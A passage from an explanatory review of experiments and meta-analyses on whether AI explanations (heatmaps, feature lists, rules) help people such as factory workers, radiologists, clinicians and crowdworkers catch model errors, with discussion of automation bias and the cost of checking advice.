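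Predictions with explanations had an effect of 0.52 compared with no help (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76, 4,589 participants) and 0.09 compared with predictions alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction.

Haag also broke down the comparison with AI-only support by the quality of the studies and by the type of explanation:

| Studies | Effect | 95% interval |
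|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The risk-of-bias ratings come from a standard checklist for randomised trials. A study could lose marks if its report did not describe how the researchers assigned people to groups, or if they excluded participants afterwards. Explanations appeared to help more in the weaker studies, so the pooled effect of 0.09 may well be too high. In the low-risk studies, the effect was not statistically significant. When Haag removed only the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

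Explanations may still have a small benefit, since the interval for the low-risk studies extends to 0.14. Weak studies also can't account for the benefit of getting an explained prediction instead of no help, because that effect was larger in the low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37).

The differences between the types of explanation are well within what chance would produce (p = 0.49). Feature attribution is the only type whose interval lies wholly above zero, but this does not show that it works better than the others. The counterfactual row also mixes different kinds of explanation, because Haag included rules like the ones Alufaisan and colleagues tested. Such a rule lists what would keep the prediction the same, rather than what would change it.

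### What 0.09 amounts to

Suppose the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The chance that a randomly chosen person with explanations does better than a randomly chosen person without them is then

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For an effect of 0.09 the chance is 52.5%, when 50% would mean no difference. For the effect of 0.52 between explained predictions and no help, it is 64%.

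In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues used to compare AI support with and without explanations, the standard deviation of people's accuracy ranged from about 5 to 12 percentage points. An effect of 0.09 standard deviations is therefore about half a point to one point of accuracy, or at most about one more correct decision in a hundred.

Even a small average improvement might be useful to a hospital that reads tens of thousands of scans a year, but explanations take time to read, and Haag's analysis did not cover decision time. An average also can't show whether people caught more of the model's mistakes or only accepted more of its correct answers.

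Single experiments are far too small to detect such an effect. An 80% chance of finding it, at the usual 5% significance threshold, would require about 1,900 people in each group, but the groups that Schemmer and colleagues compared had between 8 and 160. A single experiment that finds no benefit or a large benefit is therefore weak evidence about the average.

### Why results differ between experiments

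Schemmer and colleagues produced the early estimate in 2022 from 11 comparisons. Their pooled effect of 0.07 against AI-only support was close to Haag's, but the interval of −0.15 to 0.30 was too wide to show whether explanations helped. Their prediction interval, the range where the true effect in a new experiment of this kind would probably fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. At the bottom of that range, a person with explanations would outperform a person without them 34% of the time, and at the top, 70%.

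The best of the 11 results came from a task in which people chose insulin doses. Accuracy was 73% when people saw similar cases and 65% when they saw only the prediction, but just 15 people saw the similar cases. The worst result came from the reoffending task.

The results in Haag's larger set of studies look more uniform. About 50% of the variation between them can't be explained by chance, but this share fell to 15% after Haag removed five unusual results, and the pooled effect barely changed, at 0.10. Explanations apparently make a similar, tiny difference in most experiments and a large one in a few.

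Some of the variation comes from different definitions of an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score, such as "93% sure", as an explanation, while Haag treats a prediction with a confidence score as AI-only support. If confidence scores are useful, explanations are less likely to show a benefit in Haag's comparison, because the AI-only baseline can already include those scores.

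Whether explanations help also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. In the other, they judged whether texts were positive or negative, and the explanations contained almost no useful information that people didn't already have. Most readers can tell without help that a review is favourable, but fake reviews are much harder to recognise. In a hotel-review experiment that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

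An explanation should help a radiologist most when it points to evidence they would have missed, such as a faint line in a corner of the scan. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing the explanations that add most to what they already know. Few heatmap designers seem to do this, since their methods don't factor in what the viewer has noticed.

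### Better than the person or the model alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, set a higher standard by comparing people who worked with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They used 370 effect sizes (standardised differences like those above) from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

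The loss was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without, which is not a significant difference. The two conditions often came from different experiments, with different tasks and models, so the comparison is less direct than Haag's. Still, it gives no sign that explanations usually turn the loss into a gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

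The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered far more. When people were better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Two of the experiments used an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

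Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human checking will tend to lower average accuracy wherever the model is better at the task than the checker. They point out that checking could still be worthwhile if it prevents rare errors with very serious consequences. Average accuracy would not fully reflect that benefit, because it counts a missed bleed and a harmless false alarm equally.

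The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (effect size 0.35). This time, however, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone (p = 0.002).

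That is one of the more favourable pooled results for explanations, and it covers newer models. But the comparison is with people who had no help, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. The experiments with explanations may also have used easier tasks or stronger models. *AutoAnalysis* examines many such factors without correcting for multiple comparisons, and presents the results as ideas to test in new experiments.

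### Explanations with outcome feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn how to use explanations. Someone who sees 30 heatmaps and never finds out which predictions were right can't learn what a heatmap looks like when the model is wrong. Telling people the correct answer after each case (outcome feedback) would let them learn this.

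Berger and colleagues went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and recorded which experiments gave feedback. Only 10 papers included any. They then estimated how people with AI compared with the better of the two alone:

| Conditions with explanations | Effect | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| With feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

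Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. They estimate a 97% probability that feedback is associated with better results in conditions with explanations, but found that it made no clear difference in conditions without them.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The 24 effect sizes come from only five papers, and their interval includes both a loss and a gain. No experiment in the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the experiments in those five papers may have produced the better results. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each factor that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, including whether the human or the AI was better alone, and the pattern remained. They could not do this for unrecorded differences, and with only five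 papers there could be several.

The gain of 0.30 is also measured against the better of the person and the AI, so it doesn't show whether AI predictions with feedback but no explanations would have done as well. Two of the five papers hint that they might have. In the study by Alufaisan and colleagues, participants got feedback on the reoffending task and were still less accurate with explanations than with the prediction alone. Schemmer and colleagues report that participants in a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which used product reviews and law-school admission questions, beat both the AI and unaided people, but that explanations brought no improvement over confidence scores.

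However, the reanalysis may underestimate what feedback can do. Most of the papers report only average accuracy over a whole session, including the early cases, before people had learned anything. In three studies that reported results for each case, Berger and colleagues found that participants followed the better-performing AI more closely over time when they had informative signals to learn from.

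Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A surgeon may confirm a bleed within hours, but a radiologist may never hear about a patient who was wrongly sent home and went to another hospital. Berger and colleagues expect late or unreliable feedback to hinder learning.

### Who took part, and in what conditions

The participants in these experiments mostly did simple classification tasks, without a deadline. Berger and colleagues coded the 370 effect sizes from the 2024 analysis and found that all of them came from artificial settings in which people had a single task. The median number of cases was 30, and nearly nine in ten effect sizes came from a single session. Paid online crowdworkers supplied 164 of them. A trained controller who has used the same system for years might benefit more from explanations than these participants did, or might have stopped reading them.

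The few results from experts are no more encouraging. *Beyond AI advice* found that dermatologists did no better with explanations than with plain advice, and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study in which clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction.

Newer kinds of explanation have not clearly improved human decisions either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations from a language model and lower with persuasive ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's accuracy after they saw the prediction and again after they saw the explanation. When the AI was wrong, 33.67% of their answers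 were correct both times.

Only two of the 370 effect sizes involved a system that acts unless a person vetoes it, which is the situation a supervisor faces on the road or in a plant. In nearly all the others, the AI offered one or more answers and waited for a person to decide. In Haag's analysis, a correct decision also counts the same whether it took five seconds or a minute, but a driver with ten seconds to act could use only the five-second decision.

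## Do explanations help people notice when the model is wrong?

As the example of the 100 brain scans showed, explanations can make operators more accurate overall while they catch fewer of a tool's mistakes. How easily this happens depends on how good the model is. If it answers a yes-or-no question correctly in a share $p$ of cases, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p f + (1-p)\,r$$

where $f$ is how often the person follows a right answer and $r$ is how often the person rejects a wrong one. Underreliance lowers $f$, and overreliance lowers $r$.

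The more accurate a model is, the less average accuracy shows about how often people catch its errors. If the model is right 90% of the time, the rate at which people follow correct advice ($f$) affects average accuracy nine times as much as the rate at which they reject wrong advice ($r$). If explanations raise $f$ by one point, average accuracy stays the same even if $r$ falls by nine points. For a model that is right 99% of the time, $r$ could fall by 99 points.

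Some experiments do not measure $r$. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so $p$ was 1 and accuracy measured only how often people followed the advice. Even when some advice is wrong, overall accuracy may not reveal $r$. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 87.7% of the time with predictions alone and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. We cannot tell from those totals how many of the model's errors they caught.

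Measuring $r$ alone is also not enough, because a radiologist who rejected every prediction would catch every error but be no use to the hospital. A helpful explanation should make people reject wrong predictions more often than right ones. The gap $r-(1-f)$ measures this difference. It is 0 for someone who rejects predictions at random and 1 for someone who rejects all the wrong ones and none of the right ones.

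### Faulty circuit boards

One of the strongest results in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 workers approve or reject 200 circuit boards from images. On 28 of the boards, a component was missing, wrong or faulty. A model gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes. The workers were randomly assigned to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap marking where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. Both groups also had a picture of a faultless board for comparison, which Senoner and colleagues describe as common practice at Siemens.

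In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. They too saw a model's score, with or without a heatmap.

| Group | Followed right predictions | Overruled wrong predictions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 79.9 |
| Workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% | 95.5 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 30.1 |
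| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% | 32.9 |

Workers with heatmaps overruled nearly all the wrong predictions and hardly any of the right ones. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on faulty and faultless boards) was 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for workers who saw only the score. This 7.7-point gain is far larger than the gain of a point or less suggested by the pooled experiments. Both groups took about five seconds per board. Almost three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the model alone.

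However, the evidence about caught errors is limited because the model was wrong on only about five of the 200 boards. It missed two of the 28 defects (a 92.9% detection rate), and its balanced accuracy implies about three false alarms. On average, workers with heatmaps caught 4.8 of these five errors and workers without them caught 4.3. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but every worker saw the same images, and a different five errors might have been harder to spot on a heatmap. Defects were also more common than on a real production line, where workers may look less carefully because they rarely see one.

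Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online who had no factory experience. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7-point gain among factory workers. The benefit apparently did not depend much on expertise. When a heatmap marks an empty socket, even a beginner can look there and see that the component is missing.

### Radiologists who improved but caught fewer errors

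The radiologists' balanced accuracy was also higher with heatmaps, at 83.8% compared with 79.1%, yet they overruled a smaller share of the wrong predictions. Both can be true because the model was usually right. It found five of the seven X-rays with lesions and raised about three false alarms, so it was right on about 45 images and wrong on five. The average number of correct decisions per radiologist was then

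$$45 \times 0.724 + 5 \times 0.577 \approx 35.5 \quad \text{without heatmaps}$$

$$45 \times 0.821 + 5 \times 0.508 \approx 39.5 \quad \text{with heatmaps}$$

Radiologists with heatmaps made about 4.4 more correct decisions on the 45 images where the model was right, and about 0.3 fewer on the five where it was wrong. The gain was much larger than the loss, so their overall accuracy rose.

The improvement was real and useful. Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, but those who had them raised fewer false alarms, which would spare healthy patients a needless CT scan. The drop in errors caught, a third of a decision per radiologist, may well be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that heatmaps made radiologists worse at this. But there is no sign that heatmaps helped them catch errors. The gap between how often radiologists overruled wrong predictions and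 how often they overruled right ones hardly changed, from 30.1 to 32.9 points. With heatmaps they overruled fewer of both, as they would if they had just become more willing to agree with the model.

The results may differ from the factory's partly because a marked spot is harder to judge on an X-ray than on a circuit board. A blood vessel seen end-on can look much like a small lesion, and there is no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison. The heatmaps may also have been worse. In the comparison described earlier, Saporta and colleagues found the widest gap between heatmaps and radiologists' outlines for lung lesions.

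### Heatmaps that exposed the fault

The heatmap helped workers in the Siemens factory check the board. A heatmap could also help people check the model, by revealing that it relied on something irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with models they had trained to be biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age and has no bearing on pneumonia.

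The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read real cases of acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without a model they were right 73% of the time. Each then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. Accuracy changed as follows:

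| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost because of the biased predictions, and the difference was not significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). Heatmaps might therefore have prevented more than half of the loss or made it worse. Even if they had recovered 7.2 points, clinicians would have done better with no model.

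This result is disappointing because the heatmaps worked as people hope they will. In one case, according to the University of Michigan, the patient did not have pneumonia and the heatmap clearly highlighted features outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A clinician would have to recognise that the bright area is bone, realise that bone density is no evidence of pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction is worthless.

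Even a clinician who did all this would not have a diagnosis, whereas a factory worker who looks at the marked component has usually finished the inspection. An 80-year-old with weak bones may also have pneumonia, so rejecting the model's reason doesn't settle whether the patient has it. The clinician must then decide unaided, and unaided clinicians were wrong on more than a quarter of these cases.

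### Correct facts beside a wrong drug

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) studied explanations in words. They asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong. A wrong recommendation might be venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines favour other drugs.

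Some recommendations came without an explanation, and others came with a placebo, which stated only that the system used the patients' diagnostic codes. A feature explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. A rule explanation gave relevant prescribing advice, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Clinicians working without any recommendation scored 0.357 on average.

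| Explanation | Score with right recommendation | Score with wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians did worst when a wrong recommendation came with a feature explanation, and this was the only combination in the table that differed significantly from working unaided. But the difference between wrong recommendations with a feature explanation (0.262) and those with no explanation (0.298) is small enough to be chance. The experiment shows that feature explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong advice, but it does not establish whether they made that advice more harmful.

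The clinicians gave little sign of noticing the errors. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was 3.67 when they worked unaided and 3.62 when the recommendation was wrong. They rated wrong recommendations (3.40) almost as helpful as correct ones (3.52). They also made poor use of the correct recommendations. Always taking the recommended drug would have scored 0.667, but clinicians with recommendations averaged 0.356, about the same as without them.

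A psychiatrist can check a feature explanation against the chart, but confirming that the patient has all four characteristics doesn't help them judge the recommendation, because the patient would have those characteristics whichever drug the model recommended. A prescribing rule links a symptom to a type of drug, so a psychiatrist who knows the field can check whether the recommended drug follows it. Clinicians given wrong advice did score highest with rules, which fits this idea, although again the difference could be due to chance.

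### Naming the signs of melanoma

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to make explanations easier to check. They point out that an ordinary heatmap shows where a system found its evidence but not what that evidence was. If the heatmap marks the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds something suspicious there, the dermatologist will assume that this was the system's reason, though the system may have responded to a surgical pen mark in the same area.

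Their own system looks for signs that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two. Its explanation names the signs and outlines them on the image. A dermatologist can then check whether each sign is there.

In the experiment, 116 clinicians saw the system's predictions and later saw the same images with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy was 72.3% with predictions alone and 73.2% with explanations, which is not a significant difference. When the system was wrong, they agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them. That increase is not significant either (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9 points), but helpful explanations would have lowered agreement, and these named exactly what to look for. With explanations, the clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses rose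 by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%.

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). The follow-up used an improved system and showed only the explanation in which it was most confident, whereas the earlier study had shown every sign the system detected, including doubtful ones. Clinicians only had to make the diagnosis and no longer rated their confidence and trust for each image.

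Within that average, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Explanations would not necessarily make those 20 worse in general. Each dermatologist diagnosed only 16 images, half of them melanomas, so one changed answer moved their score by 6.25 percentage points. Many of the 20 may have changed their minds about one difficult mole and would have improved on a different set. The average gain was also small, at less than half an image per dermatologist.

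In both studies, clinicians saw the explanations only after diagnosing the same images once, so the second look may account for some of the improvement. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, at least in radiology.

It isn't clear that the 2025 gain came from catching errors. When Chanda and colleagues tracked dermatologists' eye movements, the dermatologists disagreed with the system in 109 of 753 diagnoses without explanations and in 95 of 753 with them. They looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the system, presumably because they were checking more carefully. On the images the system got wrong, their eye movements did not differ significantly with and without explanations, though one might expect extra checking there if explanations alerted them to its mistakes.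 The dermatologists may have become more accurate mainly by accepting more of the right predictions, as the radiologists seem to have done.

### False explanations of good advice

A post-hoc explanation can be wrong even when the model's answer is right. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on eight hospital doctors who chose insulin doses. The model recommended a dose, and the explanation listed the facts that had raised or lowered it. The doctors' doses differed from those of an expert panel by an average of 0.89 units with sound explanations and 1.01 units with the recommended dose alone, an improvement that was not significant.

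For ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanations so that one fact's contribution appeared next to a different fact. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially among doctors with one to three years of experience. But the measure of benefit combined dose accuracy with the doctor's confidence, so some of the drop may reflect doctors sensibly losing confidence when they read a nonsensical explanation. With eight doctors and ten cases, the study suggests a risk but is too small to measure it reliably.

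The sound explanations in this study may also have hidden the model's mistakes. Specialists reviewed the explanations, and the researchers added constraints until the explanations agreed with medical common sense. In one example, a patient's blood sugar had risen after doctors halved the lunchtime insulin, which is a reason to increase the dose. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, while the constrained explanation showed it raising the dose. The constraints changed the explanation but not the dosing model. They may have corrected a bad estimate of what the model had computed. But if the model really had treated the combination as a reason to lower the dose, the constraints removed the sign that could have led a doctor to overrule it.

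Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, ran a larger experiment on false explanations, in which 160 people tried to tell three styles of architecture apart. A language model supplied the advice and the explanations. Because the advice was always right, the experiment could measure how false explanations affect people's use of good advice and what they learn, but not whether they catch errors. Afterwards the participants classified new buildings without help.

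| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and false explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While they had the advice, people given false explanations were significantly less accurate than people given correct ones, but not significantly less accurate than people given advice alone. Since the advice was always right, every mistake came from rejecting it. Spitzer and colleagues interpret the larger number of harmful rejections in the false-explanation group as overreliance, but rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Some participants presumably noticed that the explanation did not fit the building and rejected the answer too. An operator who has learned to distrust a model when its explanations look wrong will make the same mistake whenever the explanation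 is wrong but the answer is right.

To recognise a wrong answer, people need their own idea of the right one, and false explanations can apparently damage that idea even when the advice is correct. Participants who had seen false explanations later scored 54.6% when describing the three styles in their own words, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the advice, a significant difference. They were also less accurate on new buildings, but not significantly so.

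### What a person can check by looking

The studies with favourable and unfavourable results differ in what the explanation allowed people to verify. At the Siemens factory, the heatmap pointed to a component, and the worker could glance at the faultless board to see whether the component was right, without knowing anything about the model. It hardly mattered whether the heatmap was faithful, because being pointed to the right place is useful however the software found it. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the heatmap was useful only as evidence about the model, so it had to be faithful and the clinician had to draw the right conclusion from it. The four facts about a depressed patient were easy to verify but did not bear on whether the drug was wrong.

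Whether an explanation helps people notice a fault also depends on the kind of fault. A model can base its answer on the wrong part of an image, use the right part and still give the wrong answer, or miss something completely.

| Fault | What a faithful heatmap marks | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant evidence, such as bone density | The irrelevant part | Recognise it and know that it is irrelevant |
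| Relevant evidence, wrong answer | The same part as for a right answer | Examine that part and judge it independently |
| Missed finding | Often nothing near the finding | Search the whole image |

The heatmap itself looks wrong only when it highlights irrelevant evidence. Some irrelevant evidence, such as the metal clip on a brain scan, should be easier to notice than low bone density because it is a separate object with a sharp outline. Many of the clinicians who saw low bone density highlighted had also probably never seen such a heatmap before.

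A heatmap can look reasonable when the model uses the right part of the image but gives the wrong answer. If the network mistakes a blood vessel for a lesion, a faithful heatmap marks the vessel, and a radiologist who also takes it for a lesion will see the heatmap as confirmation. The heatmap narrows the search, but the radiologist still has to judge what the marked spot is. Narrowing the search is enough when that judgement is easy, as with a missing component, but not when the person finds the spot ambiguous. Naming the sign, as the melanoma system does, makes the judgement more specific but not necessarily easier. A dermatologist may agree that a mole has a grey pattern and still not know whether it is a melanoma.

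This account fits the results, but none of these experiments tested it directly. The factory task differed from the medical ones in many other ways. Its model was more accurate, and the workers caught 86.4% of the errors even without heatmaps, whereas the radiologists caught 57.7%. Heatmaps may work better for people who are already good at spotting errors. A direct test would use the same people and images and vary only how easily people could verify what the heatmap marked.

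Explanations that highlight evidence help least when the model misses a finding. If a tool overlooks a thin bleed and reports a normal scan, its heatmap may have no bright area for the radiologist to question. A radiologist who relies on the heatmap to decide where to look then has less reason to search the unmarked areas, including the one with the bleed.

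## Why do people accept a wrong answer that comes with reasons?

People often follow a computer's wrong advice even when they could have discovered the error. Researchers call this automation bias, and studied it well before explanations of neural networks were common. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, reports that operators grow complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

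Explanations usually don't help people much in spotting wrong answers, even though a bad reason should expose a bad answer. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Conti, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often neither improve their accuracy nor reduce automation bias. Researchers disagree about why.

### Reasons as a sign of competence

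People may barely read the explanation, and trust the system more because it gives reasons, as a competent colleague would. If so, they would agree with it more often whether it is right or wrong.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found roughly this pattern in studies with 1,626 people, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were favourable or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Those who had its help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, with key phrases highlighted in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so explanations brought no overall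 improvement over confidence scores.

On the book reviews, however, explanations made people about five points more accurate when the AI was wrong. People saw the correct answer after every review, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to them, so they learned to ignore it.

A highlight is also one-sided evidence, so these results don't prove that people treated the explanation as a sign of competence. If a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, and the AI highlights the praise, a hurried reader may never reach the ending. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI and analysed a sample of the answers. In that sample, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, 29 said they used them to read faster, and only 17 said they used them to check the AI. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both answers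 made people less likely to accept wrong ones, which suggests that the explanation's content mattered too.

Experiments with meaningless heatmaps provide better evidence for the competence account. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which some participants saw words highlighted at random. They were 7 percentage points more accurate than people with AI-only support, compared with a gain of 10 points for people who saw real heatmaps, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights can't help anyone check an answer, but they could have raised accuracy by making people follow the AI more, because the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%.

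### What a check is worth

People may also know perfectly well that the advice could be wrong and decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of getting the answer right. In a simple version of this idea, a check is worth making if

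$$p\,q\,L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $q$ the share of errors that a check catches, $L$ the cost of an error and $c$ the cost of the check.

Suppose the advice is wrong 5% of the time, each error does 100 units of harm, and a check catches 80% of errors. A check then prevents 0.05 × 0.80 × 100 = 4 units of harm on average. If it takes time worth 6 units to the person, a sensible person skips it.

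In this model, an explanation helps only by making the check easier or more likely to catch errors. Cutting the effort from 6 units to 3 would be enough to make checking worthwhile. Making the check perfect would not, because it would then be worth 5 units and still take 6 units of effort. An explanation can also make checking easier but discourage people from doing it. If the reasons look so competent that the person thinks only 2% of answers are wrong, the check seems to be worth 1.6 units, and they will skip it even if it takes only 3 units of effort. People may therefore accept a wrong answer both because the reasons look competent and because checking takes effort.

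Two things make checking even less attractive. First, a person who checks will sometimes overturn a right answer. If that happens with 2% of the right answers, and each such mistake also does 100 units of harm, the value of the check falls by 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9 units, to 2.1. Second, the person who spends time checking is often not the one harmed by an error, as when a radiologist misses a bleed and the patient suffers. If the radiologist feels only a tenth of that harm, a check worth 4 units overall is worth 0.4 to the radiologist.

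In a sense, better models make the problem worse. If advice is wrong 1% of the time, the original check is worth 0.8 units, and hardly anyone would make it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that accepting a wrong answer may even be the correct strategy. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure. By the usual definition, this is still overreliance whenever the AI is wrong.

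### Highlighted paths through a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people to test whether the effort of checking an answer affects how often people accept a wrong one. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The main explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

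In small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, the highlighted path did not change how often they accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it made them accept wrong answers less often, as expected if people save effort by checking a path instead of searching for one. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but did not find one. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough, which is possible, but they offered that reason only after seeing the result.

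Other changes to the effort of checking and the reward had the expected effects. People who got the path as a long list of directions, such as "left" and "up", accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw it highlighted. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the payment for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In the final study, participants chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and a smaller sum for a maze with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation when the maze was medium-sized than when it was small.

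The written directions also test the competence account. A tedious list of directions did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation, although it should have if reasons won people's trust merely by being there. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the people who saw written directions later, instead of assigning them at random alongside the others. They had also removed whatever they thought might build trust, calling the system only "the AI" and its answers "suggestions", whereas the AI in Bansal and colleagues' experiments was named Marvin. A competence effect may therefore have had little chance to appear in the mazes.

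The effort of checking also can't explain everything that Bansal and colleagues found. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews were too easy for an explanation to save any effort, and that the arguments about the logic questions were too hard to follow. This would account for explanations failing to help, but not for people becoming less accurate when the AI was wrong. For that to happen, the reasons must also have persuaded or distracted them.

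### Reasons that settle the answer

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the review experiments, argue that explanations can make answers easier to check only for some tasks. They think explanations help people decide to the extent that they let people verify the answer, but most explanations only describe how the model reached it. Highlighted words show what led an AI to call a review favourable, but someone who reads only those words still can't tell whether the review is favourable. If the question is where Einstein was born, and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer from the highlighted words.

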